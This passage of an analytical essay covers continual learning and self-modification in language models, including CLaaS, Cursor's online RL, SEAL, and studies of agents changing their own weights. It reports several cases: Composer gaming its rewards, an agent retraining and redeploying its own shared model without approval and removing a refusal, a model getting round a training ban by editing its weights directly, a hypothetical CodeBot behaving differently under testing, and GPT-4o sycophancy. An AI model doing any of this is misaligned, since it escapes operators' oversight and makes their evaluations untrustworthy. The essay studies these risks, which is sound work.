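Engineers call this correcting version the delta rule and usually present it as another kind of linear attention. In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) added a factor that lets old contents fade, and noted that the layer's state can be read as fast weights trained by gradient descent at test time. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), 75% of the layers in the open model Qwen3.5 are of this type. Whether Qwen3.5 changes its weights with every token therefore depends on whether the state of these layers counts as weights.

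Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, extend this rewriting to small models with several layers, provided the last one is a plain table. They also retrained a language model with the sign of the inner step reversed, so that every update increased the inner error. Its perplexity was 16.19, slightly better than the original's 16.43. Outer-loop training had apparently adapted the model to use whatever the inner loop produced, so an inner update need not reduce the inner error to be useful.

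The title claims somewhat more than the theorem proves. When the inner loop updates all the layers of the small model, the rule for matching queries with keys changes as the text goes on, which ordinary linear attention doesn't allow. The proof also doesn't cover TTT-E2E, because that method's loss comes from the network's final predictions.

Conversely, a frozen transformer that reads a prompt can be described as one whose weights have changed. Suppose an MLP has a single weight of 2. Without a prompt, the attention layer passes it the number 1, and the output is 2. With a prompt, attention passes it 3, and the output is 6. Deleting the prompt and changing the weight to 6 would give the same answer. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a change almost always exists for real transformer blocks, and that it is one column of numbers times one row.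 No computer carries out this update, and it differs from one token to the next. The paper also points out that any series of additions to a table can be written as gradient descent on some loss. Being able to describe a process as gradient descent is therefore weak evidence that the system is learning in any way that should worry its operators.

### Weights, state and text

A rule that no parameter may change during use is unstable because an engineer could break it or comply with it by renaming a table, without changing any output. Read strictly, the rule forbids the layers in Qwen3.5, and if it also covers implicit changes, it forbids prompts.

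The obvious fix, protecting only the slow weights, would let CodeBot learn from every customer indefinitely, as long as it kept what it learned in an adapter. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, write the memory of such models as S_t = U_θ(S_{t−1}, x_t), where the state S changes with each token and the learned parameters θ (the slow weights) do not. But any changed table of weights equals the original table plus a difference, and an engineer can store the difference separately, as adapters already do, and call it state.

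Supporters of a strict rule can reply that fast weights differ from a prompt in size and readability, whatever notation is used. The 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E has 88 million fast weights, which take up 176 megabytes at two bytes each, while 128,000 tokens of English text take up about half a megabyte. An operator can also read a file of notes and delete a bad instruction, but a table of fast weights holds the sum of many overlapping updates, like the output (3, 5) above, in which part of the first value is mixed with the second. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), all the layers write to one shared memory, which probably makes it even harder to trace where its contents came from.

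The argument from readability is stronger than the argument from size. Ordinary attention also stores numbers that nobody can read, and it stores more of them. A transformer of the same size has 24 layers and keeps roughly 3,000 numbers per layer for each token, so it holds more than 88 million numbers after about 1,200 tokens. A fixed rule computes the fast weights from the text, so an operator who has kept the text and the starting weights can recreate them. Their unreadability becomes a problem when the text is gone and the fast weights are the only record of it.

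Fast weights are an unreliable record of what a model has read. Suppose a text says that someone put a key in a pantry and later moved it to a bedroom. After thousands of tokens about other things, the model should still answer "bedroom". Kim and Kothari trained a fast-weight model with 760 million parameters on delayed questions like this, and its accuracy on a separate test of facts buried in long texts rose from 25.6% to 31.1%. On the longest texts, of about 8,000 tokens, it was still only 19.6%. Larger models may well do better, but an operator can't assume that a safety instruction given at the start of a long job is still in the weights at the end, or that a withdrawn instruction is gone.

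The operator decides whether the fast weights persist after the job. Feng and colleagues reset them after each document, and Ouyang and colleagues after each answer, but the update rules don't require this. Tandon and colleagues cite earlier work on a robot that adapted to video of its workstation and improved much more without the reset.

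## Learning from use and carrying it forward

When an operator keeps an update, the next job starts from the changed weights, so both gains and mistakes can build up over months of use. A system that learns this way repeatedly logs what the model does, scores it, turns the scores into a weight update, and loads the new weights into the model serving users.

### Training on each attack as it arrives

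In *CLaaS* (short for "continual learning as a service", 2026), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues built the whole loop as a service that developers can connect to with one line of code. One graphics chip runs the model that answers, and the system saves every exchange. A second chip trains an adapter on the saved exchanges, and the system swaps each new version into the running model. A training step takes 5 to 10 seconds and a conversation takes 30 to 60, so training does not delay replies.

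A deployed agent gets only one try at each situation. It cannot send a customer eight different emails to see which works best, so it cannot use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. CLaaS instead trains on each attempt repeatedly. It stores exchanges in a replay buffer, draws 32 of them at random for each update, and removes each exchange after a set number of updates.

After a few updates, however, the model differs from the one that produced the older exchanges. Training corrects for this by dividing the probability that the current model gives to a response by the probability that the earlier version gave it. If the probability of a good response has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, this ratio is 1.5. Two of the three algorithms that Fallah and colleagues tried cap the ratio at 1.2 for good responses, and past that point the response no longer affects the weights.

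The researchers tested the system on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. In each of 100 scenarios, the model had rules to follow, such as never revealing a codeword or always writing formal English. Another model had up to three tries at making it break a rule, with feedback after each try, and a program checked every reply. Without learning, Qwen3-8B kept its rules 54.3% of the time against a single try but only 27.2% against three. The scenarios arrived in five blocks of 20, and after each block the researchers tested the updated model on all five blocks.

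| Method | Success on blocks not yet seen | Points lost on earlier blocks | Final success on all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past feedback in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that train a model using only whether each reply passed. SDPO also uses written feedback. It gives the original prompt and the feedback to a teacher, which is a slowly changing copy of the model, and training moves the model's word probabilities towards the teacher's. The model receives only the prompt, so it gradually learns to respond as if it had the feedback too.

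The model learned a lot from at most 300 attacks. The 61% on unseen blocks is a better measure of that learning than the final 75%, which includes scenarios the model had trained on. But every user message in the stream was an attack, so a model that treated every user as an attacker might have scored just as well. The researchers also tested for forgetting only on earlier attacks, not on Qwen3-8B's other abilities, such as arithmetic and coding.

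The training was sensitive to its settings. With REINFORCE++, final success rose from 31.2% to 43.9% when exchanges stayed in the buffer for 25 updates instead of one, but at 50 the training collapsed. Too high a learning rate could ruin the model within one or two blocks. Fallah and colleagues found good settings by trying many on the same task. The operators of a live service would have to choose settings before they knew what users would send.

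### Updates in commercial products

Few products have a program that can distinguish good replies from bad, so most have to learn from what their users do. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains Tab on the suggestions that users accept and reject. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, one round takes one and a half to two hours, and the aim is to show a suggestion only if the user is likely enough to accept it. For example, suppose the reward is 3 for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 3p − (1 − p), which is higher than the reward for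 showing nothing only if p is above 25%.

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users were therefore accepting about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when not to make one.

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, in each round Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. Each round takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and replies came 10.3% faster.

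Composer's rewards had two loopholes. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, which spared it a bad score. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor closed both loopholes by changing the training. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulation, because people who need working code will notice. That may be true of code that fails, but customers can easily mistake an unnecessary question for carefulness, and Cursor caught the excess of questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits.

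Industrial cameras can learn from far fewer examples. In November 2025, the machine vision software company MVTec announced a classifier that typically needs only five to ten pictures to learn something new, and can do so on an ordinary processor (MVTec, 2025). In MVTec's manual, *Continual Learning*, a network that can tell three kinds of object apart learns a fourth, bananas, from pictures of bananas alone. A person decides when to add a class and supplies the pictures, so the classifier doesn't change while it is sorting parts. MVTec promises that the classifier will still recognise the old classes, but gives no figures. The manual includes a step for testing old and new classes together, so a factory that wants to check this has to keep some of its old pictures, even though the training doesn't need them.

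These are narrow products. As of December 2026, the leading general models probably still do not update their weights in service, though the latest evidence is from the summer. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, which introduces a test of how well models absorb new information, describes language models as "deployed as mostly static artifacts". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls the inability to learn continually one of the biggest obstacles to truly general models. A laboratory could be running a continually learning model internally without announcing it. Composer is only a partial exception. It specialises in code, and each version stays fixed until the next replaces it. Cursor builds recent versions on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

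### Catastrophic forgetting

One reason for the caution is that a network trained on a new task often loses its ability to do earlier ones. Researchers have known about this since the 1980s and call it catastrophic forgetting. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that it also affects language models and that larger ones forget more.

A network with two weights can show why learning a new task can damage performance on an old one. Suppose the network predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its old task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), which it does correctly with weights (1, 0). The new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 1). The network outputs 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4 and the gradient is −4 for both weights. A step with a learning rate of 0.25 changes the weights to (2, 1), which solves the new task exactly, but the network now outputs 2 instead of 1 for the old input. The gradient came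 from the new task alone, so the step changed both weights equally, even though the old answer depends only on w₁.

The weights (1, 2) would have solved both tasks. They are the only pair that fits both examples, so replay finds them by mixing old examples into the new training. Replay requires keeping the old data, which may be very large or belong to customers who want it deleted. Some methods therefore store only a few examples from each task, or have the model generate its own examples to replay. The buffer in CLaaS contains only recent exchanges and none of the model's original training data, so it gives less protection than the term "replay" implies.

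James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2017, called elastic weight consolidation. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Training then minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here L(θ) is the loss on the new task, θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how much the old task depends on weight i. In simple cases like this one, it is the average squared rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. On the old input (1, 0), the output changes as much as w₁ does and does not depend on w₂, so F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0. The penalty therefore applies only to changes in w₁. The sum of loss and penalty is lowest at (1, 2), where the network gets both tasks right without seeing the old example again.

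A large network rarely has weights that its old tasks do not use at all, so in practice the penalty forces a compromise. It also protects outdated facts along with useful skills. Suppose the right answer for the old input (1, 0) changes to 3. With λ = 2, training minimises (w₁ − 3)² + (w₁ − 1)² and ends at w₁ = 2, which was never the right answer. Replay would have the same problem if the stored examples still gave the old answer.

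### Notes or new weights

An operator can avoid all this by keeping the weights fixed and giving the model better notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods of adapting a model, nearly always with Qwen3-8B. Two rewrite the model's instructions, and four train all its weights. The other two compress text, either into a small block of numbers or, like in-place test-time training, into fast weights.

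In one test the model had to learn three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the best version, improved performance on the finance questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT, which trains the weights on new material while keeping the model close to its previous version, finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. This is a real advantage for weight updates, but a somewhat artificial one, because GEPA could carry only one prompt forward in the test. In practice, an operator could save the finance prompt and bring it back when needed.

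Another test used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. SDFT's score on facts that had not changed fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15. The paper calls this failure "catastrophic memorizing", in which the model keeps outdated facts and loses correct ones. But the paper's appendix reports that many of the supposed changes were only reformatting. Once the researchers filtered these out, most of the damage disappeared, and so did most of the learning. SDFT no longer learned the new facts at all, and the best methods, GRPO and a version of SDPO, raised the score on changed facts only from 0.17 to about 0.22 in the last round. None of the eight methods let the model look up a fact when asked for it, which would be the obvious way to handle a changed fact.

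The researchers also had the model use companies' annual reports to predict whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. After training on successive years, SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on later ones, while the methods that rewrote prompts did worse on future years than on past ones. However, each year had only 50 test reports, and by the end only one later year was left, so the 62% probably means 31 correct answers out of 50, which random guessing would match or beat about 6% of the time.

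Notes worked better for office tasks. The agent had to carry out chains of actions in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A file of lessons from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's rate from 0% to 40.0%, but it used successful runs by a stronger agent, so this was closer to copying an expert than to learning from experience.

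*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most settings. That may be right for small models. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, likewise find that learning from the prompt is quick and uses few resources but typically cannot match the gains from weight updates. But writing good notes is a difficult skill, and an eight-billion-weight model is a poor test of how much notes can achieve.

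HunterJay, a writer on the forum LessWrong, relies on that skill in *Prosaic Continual Learning*. After each task, the model would write a few short notes to keep permanently in its prompt and longer documentation to consult when needed. In HunterJay's example, the model can read a million tokens at once and reserves half of that for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days. By then a better model will probably be out, and it can inherit the notes and shorten them. A customer's specially trained weights would instead need training again for the new model.

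HunterJay also argues that a day's or even a month's work contains too little data to teach a model much through its weights. CLaaS is evidence against this, since a few hundred exchanges were enough to change one behaviour a great deal, but it had an automatic grader, which most offices lack. Cursor avoids the shortage by pooling data from a very large number of users. HunterJay's argument is strongest for a firm that wants an assistant to remember its own procedures, because such a firm has neither an automatic grader nor a large pool of users.

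*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, on a more ambitious kind of learning: inventing new fields, and then further fields that build on those, without outside help, as humanity has done since 30,000 BC. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this. If they can, he argues, they will need continual weight updates, because they already struggle with complicated, interconnected material unlike anything in their original training. Keeping centuries of new science only in the prompt would be an extreme case of the same difficulty. He thinks no system of notes could give a 15-year-old the expertise that comes from 20 years of learning a field.

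Frozen models have handled unfamiliar material better than this argument might imply. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiments, they worked out the rules of new games and wrote them down as programs. But those rules were small enough to test within a single game, and nobody has run an experiment in which each discovery depends on thousands of earlier ones that exist only in the notes.

HunterJay partly concedes the point and expects real gains in intelligence only when developers train the next model. The two views differ mainly over how long the wait between models can be. HunterJay argues that if the wait shrank to a day or an hour, and each new model absorbed its predecessor's notes, the result would be functionally no different from continual learning. Cursor's five-hour cycle is already close to that for one product.

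*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls it plausible that readable, limited updates would suffice for most office work. Companies might keep models with unlimited weight updates mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots of them, though the essay leaves open how likely this is. Competition could change this if models with unlimited updates proved much more capable, or if open models offered such updates first. The essay lists cancer research among the problems that might require unlimited updates. Curing cancer was also Arbital's example of an order for a task-directed AGI, so a task with a clear end may still require learning that cannot be recorded in notes.

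## Systems that choose or write their own updates

Developers decided what CodeBot, CLaaS and Cursor's models would learn from, and when. Other systems leave some of these choices to the model. An update is self-chosen if the system decided to make it or wrote its content. In recent experiments, models have written their own training material, retrained themselves without being told to, and changed their weights directly without training.

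### Writing the training material

Test-time training follows the formula θ' = T(θ, D; λ), where engineers fix the training procedure T and the settings λ, and the data D come from the task. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe SEAL, a system in which the model writes D itself and, in one experiment, also chooses λ. They call this output a self-edit.

For example, to learn the contents of a short encyclopedia passage, the model receives the passage with the prompt "List several implications derived from the content" and writes a set of statements. An ordinary training procedure then fits an adapter to those statements, and the adapted model answers questions about the passage without the passage in its context.

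SEAL uses an outer loop to train the model to write more useful self-edits, the statements it learns from. The model writes five self-edits for the same passage, and SEAL trains a separate adapter on each and grades each adapted version's answers to questions. If the five versions get 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2 questions right, SEAL picks the self-edit that led to 3 and trains the model to write more like it. A self-edit that greatly improves one version of the model may not improve a later one, so SEAL has to generate and grade new self-edits in every round.

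Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, using passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Without the passage in view, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised accuracy only to 33.5%. Adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%, and after two rounds of the outer loop, with 50 passages each, it reached 47.0%. Training with statements from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, gave a similar accuracy of 46.3%.

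These gains require a lot of computation. The system has to train and test a model to grade each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 self-edits in those two rounds need roughly four to six hours of compute time. The researchers chose SQuAD because the model understands its passages well when they are in the prompt. A single short passage is therefore better placed in the prompt, and SEAL makes sense mainly for collections of text too large to fit there.

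In the other experiment, a model with one billion weights chose how to train itself on ARC puzzles. It could select rotations and other transformations of the examples, the learning rate, and the number of passes through the data. In five attempts at each of eight puzzles, its choices led to a correct answer 29 times out of 40 (72.5%), compared with 8 (20%) before the outer loop had trained it. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. SEAL's choices did worse than the settings that Akyürek and colleagues had worked out by hand, which solved all eight.

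The reward depends only on questions about the current passage, so a self-edit that teaches that passage well receives the full reward even if it damages the model's other knowledge. When the researchers applied self-edits one after another, performance on earlier passages gradually declined. They suggest penalising such losses in the reward.

People still control most of the process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the software around the model, but that SEAL restricts it to data and settings for a fixed update procedure. The model also doesn't choose when to learn. In SEAL, the arrival of a passage triggers the update, and in *SIA-W*, weight updates begin once the harness has matured. Zweiger and colleagues imagine a later version that could decide to update its weights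 partway through its reasoning.

The SEAL paper also proposes letting the model write its own test questions, because SEAL now works only with text that comes with questions and known answers. This would make far more text usable, but it would remove the main outside check. A model that misread a passage could write false statements and then write questions that reward them, much as a majority vote rewards a popular wrong answer.

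### Retraining without an instruction

SEAL is designed to update its weights. The coding agent in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 study by the AI security company Irregular, had only an ordinary maintenance job.

Companies that run an open model on their own machines often use it for several purposes. Irregular built a small system of this kind, in which one copy of a model powered a coding agent and another powered an application the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same saved weights.

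The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, a request to add a column containing the rating minus 1.09 should become `kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`. Kelp could not have been in any model's training data, and the application scored 0% on the test queries.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deploying a new model. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, and tools for evaluating, training and deploying models. It traced the wrong answers to the shared model, trained that model, and replaced it. The application and every new instance of the coding agent then ran on the changed weights.

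An agent could do all this without aiming to improve itself. It was repairing a faulty component, which happened to be the model it ran on. Arbital's argument for the ban concentrates on an AI that seeks greater ability because ability helps with almost any goal. Here, a narrow goal and a standard engineering technique were enough to lead the agent to change its own model.

Whether agents proposed training depended heavily on their environment. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application, such as, presumably, putting the rules of kelp in its prompt. Capable models proposed training even when there was no hint of it in the task or the code they were working on.

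Agents proposed updates more reliably than they completed them. An agent can fail at assembling good examples, training on them without ruining the model, or putting the new version into service. The study is therefore better evidence of what agents will try than of how often they will succeed. Its conditions also favoured retraining, since the agent had every tool it needed and a model that could not do the job. An agent that uses a hosted model through an API usually cannot access the weights. But none of the permissions in Irregular's system was unusual on its own, and a company might well give all of them to a maintenance agent.

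Irregular also showed side effects unrelated to kelp. A retrained model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source, and an agent's training could remove a refusal the model had learned. Because the services shared one model, each change affected all of them. An engineer who reviewed only the repaired application might see correct kelp queries and miss the other changes.

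Under Yudkowsky's version of the ban, the AI should not want to improve itself beyond what the job requires. That rule does not clearly settle this case. Training went too far if a longer prompt would have fixed the application. Otherwise, the job arguably required training, and the agent would have been the one to judge whether it did. The task was bounded in that it specified a result the agent could reach and then stop, but it left the method open, and the new weights remained in use afterward.

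The IDAIS statement calls for explicit human approval, which nobody gave. An operator who had granted the agent access to the training tools and the release process might still believe it was acting within its permissions. Irregular concludes that training and deployment can each be legitimate, yet together produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised.

### Editing weights without training

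An operator might respond by taking the training tools away. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a model under nearly those conditions in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, to get better at competition mathematics by changing its own weights. The software switched off gradients and blocked any code that ran an optimizer, the part of a training program that applies the updates.

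Each session begins with a diagnosis, in which the model answers 256 practice problems and receives the graded results. On each turn after that, it can either write Python code that reads and replaces weights, run itself on practice problems with or without its current edit, or inspect its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. It may run itself up to 20 times and execute code up to 200 times. The copy of the model that does the reasoning keeps its original weights, so a bad edit cannot impair its judgement.

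In the first session that produced a usable edit, the limit was 4,096 tokens per answer. The model ran out of tokens on 80.5% of the practice problems, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it failed to stop. It then compared its hidden states at layer 8 for 20 finished answers and 20 unfinished ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction u. The model changed the two tables through which layer 8 writes its output according to the formula

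W ← W − αuuᵀW

with α = 0.05. For any input, this shrinks the part of the output that lies along u by 5% and leaves the rest alone. Take u = (0.6, 0.8) and an output of (2, 11). The part along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10. The edit subtracts 5% of it, or 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), and the output becomes (1.7, 10.6). The part along u is now 9.5, and the part at right angles to it is still 5.

The researchers had supplied a helper function for this operation, but the model chose the direction, the layer and the strength after edits to later layers had made its answers worse.

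### The paired test

The model judges its edits with what Fan and colleagues call a paired test. The edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a model's output. For problem i, let d_i be the share of correct answers with the edit minus the share without it. The estimated effect is the average over m problems:

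δ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m) / m

Its standard error, a measure of how far chance might have moved the result, is the standard deviation of the d_i divided by √m.

In the last test of the layer-8 edit, for example, the edited and unedited versions each answered 39 problems three times, giving 117 pairs of answers. Only the edited version was right in 14 pairs, and only the unedited version was right in 4. The estimated gain is (14 − 4)/117, or 8.5 percentage points. Pairing helps because both versions answer the same problems, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The comparison is still inexact because the same weights with the same seed sometimes produce different answers, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the edit caused the change.

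Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. A paired test is much weaker than a proof, and it can mislead when it uses the same practice problems the model used to find the edit. On 490 problems that had not appeared in any session, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the layer-8 edit raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 58.3%.

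Fan and colleagues then added a check. Before the model submits an edit, the software tests it on 256 reserved practice problems that the model can't read, shows it the result, and lets it submit or withdraw. These are the first eight sessions with the check:

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems | Decision | Accuracy on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 points | Submitted | 57.8% |
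| 2 | Five times one direction subtracted in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | 61.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Decay rate raised in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 6 | Decay rate lowered in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | 63.8% |

Session 2 used the same formula as the layer-8 edit, but with α = 5, which reverses the component along the chosen direction u and makes it four times as large. For example, a component of 10 becomes 10 − 50 = −40.

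The best result came from a simpler change in Session 8, which added 0.5 to the time-step bias in all 48 of the model's gated delta layers. This bias affects how fast old contents fade from memory. According to the model's own explanation, the change makes the layers forget faster, and long reasoning gets stuck less often.

The 6.6-point gain is too large to be chance, but it probably reflects more finished answers rather than greater mathematical skill. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, which is enough to account for nearly all of the gain. Zuo and colleagues' model also improved partly because it learned to finish its answers. A higher token limit might have recovered some of the same answers, but it would have required more computation on every problem, whereas the edit adds none. The edit also did some harm, since 182 answers were right only without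 it, compared with 439 that were right only with it. Some of these differences would have occurred anyway.

The check screened out edits that did nothing, but it predicted the size of gains poorly. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same score on the reserved problems. On the new problems, session 1 gained half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero, while session 8 gained more than six points.

### Separate attempts, not a growing series

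Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use never fell over the eight sessions, rising from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and finally 63.8%. But every session started from the base weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the sessions were separate attempts at the same job and did not build on each other. Three of them happened to produce results in ascending order, and three different results in random order would be ascending one time in six. Had session 8 come first, the same procedure would have replaced its edit with worse ones.

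The experiment therefore does not show whether the edits from sessions 2 and 8 would work together or, more importantly, whether the edited model would be better at editing itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey published two months earlier, distinguishes repeated optimisation from recursive improvement, in which a gain makes the system better at producing further gains. Wen finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next update, but does not find that their self-improvement is unrestricted or reliably accelerating. The eight sessions do not change that assessment. SEAL fits the limited case because its outer loop makes the model better at writing self-edits.

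Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 did much worse at the same task. The two-billion-weight model wrote code that failed nine times out of ten, described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights", and made no edit. The four-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights. In each of its 17 paired tests, the edited version solved nothing, while the unedited one solved 40% to 50% of the problems. It kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end. The nine-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not reveal any loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

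Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That is plausible, but they report only one full session for each smaller model on its own weights. The 27-billion-weight model also withdrew its edit under the same token limit as the others. All its successful edits came from sessions with a shorter limit, which allowed many more tests. The smaller models never had sessions with that limit.

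A second task gives a fairer comparison. For each model size, the researchers copied the model and overwrote eight rows of one weight table with strong noise, after which the copy could solve nothing. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupted. Under equal conditions, the three smaller models made no progress. The largest calculated the ratio of the biggest weight to the typical weight in each table, which was 1,397 in one table and at most about 162 in the others. It capped the extreme values, raising the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

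The model had found the right table but wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread, so it also applied the cap to 19 healthy tables. When the researchers kept only the change to the damaged table, accuracy was 55.0%, 22 points higher than with all 20 changes. The model did not detect this in its own tests because it compared its edit only with the broken copy, not with a narrower repair.

### What a ban on training would miss

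In a test by Fan and colleagues, a model made itself more accurate by editing its weights directly, even though its Python session blocked gradients and optimizers, kept its code off the graphics chips, and had no network access. An operator would probably use the same restrictions to enforce a rule against training. The model needed permission to write to the weights and a way to run the result. A ban on "training" therefore doesn't rule out direct edits, just as a task that specifies only an outcome doesn't rule out training.

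The original ban was mainly meant to ensure that people understand the system they are monitoring, and a direct edit is easier to understand than a trained adapter. Anyone can read and reverse the change from session 8, which adds 0.5 to one set of numbers in 48 layers. The adapter that SEAL trains on a page of statements contains many thousands of small changes that nobody can interpret one by one.

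People can know exactly what an edit changed without knowing how it will affect the model's behavior. The researchers evaluated the three submitted edits on mathematics, but making a model's memory fade faster could affect almost anything it does with a long text, including how well it follows instructions from the beginning. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that an operation of the same form, with a different direction, can remove a model's refusals. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every self-edited model for safety as well as for the task, and having a person confirm it before anyone uses it.

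The two studies differ in whether the AI was told to change a model's weights, which matters for how urgent this is. Irregular's agent had training tools and chose to retrain the model unprompted. Fan and colleagues told their model to edit its weights and gave it functions for doing so, so their study doesn't show whether an agent that found no training tools would think of direct edits by itself.

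## What weight updates do to safety training and test results

Someone who approves a weight update usually knows what it should improve, but needs a new test to find out what else it changed, because earlier results are from the version it replaced.

### How test results go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns from its users for six months. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with exploiting known security holes. Some of its users are security researchers who discuss such holes for good reasons. As it learns from them, CodeBot gets better at exploiting the holes, although nobody intended this. The Initiative calls this capability drift.

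CodeBot's refusals weaken too. Users sometimes object to a refusal, usually for a legitimate reason, such as needing the code to test a client's network. CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, so after thousands of these exchanges it complies more often when they object. A criminal who gets the code is just as satisfied as a professional, so both exchanges change the weights in the same direction. Only information from outside the conversation, such as a report of the crime, could reverse the change.

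CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users. Repeating the tests would then measure only how it behaves when tested. If its weights were also updated on the test conversations, frequent testing could train it to pass the tests.

Something close to the hypothetical erosion of refusals has happened in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, with training that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that had each looked beneficial probably combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The model did well in standard tests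 and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI missed the problem despite a full round of testing before a single update, and a system that learned from the same kind of ratings every few hours would leave much less time to notice one.

Frequent testing can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 points. A test of 440 requests has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it can't reliably detect the drop from one version to the next. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at Composer's pace of one every five hours, the model refuses only 80%. Testers would see the decline if they compared each version with the original tested checkpoint.

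### Lost refusals after harmless training

CodeBot's users argue with it about refusals, but training can weaken refusals even when the data has nothing to do with harmful requests. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on everyday instructions and answers, and both then gave more harmful responses.

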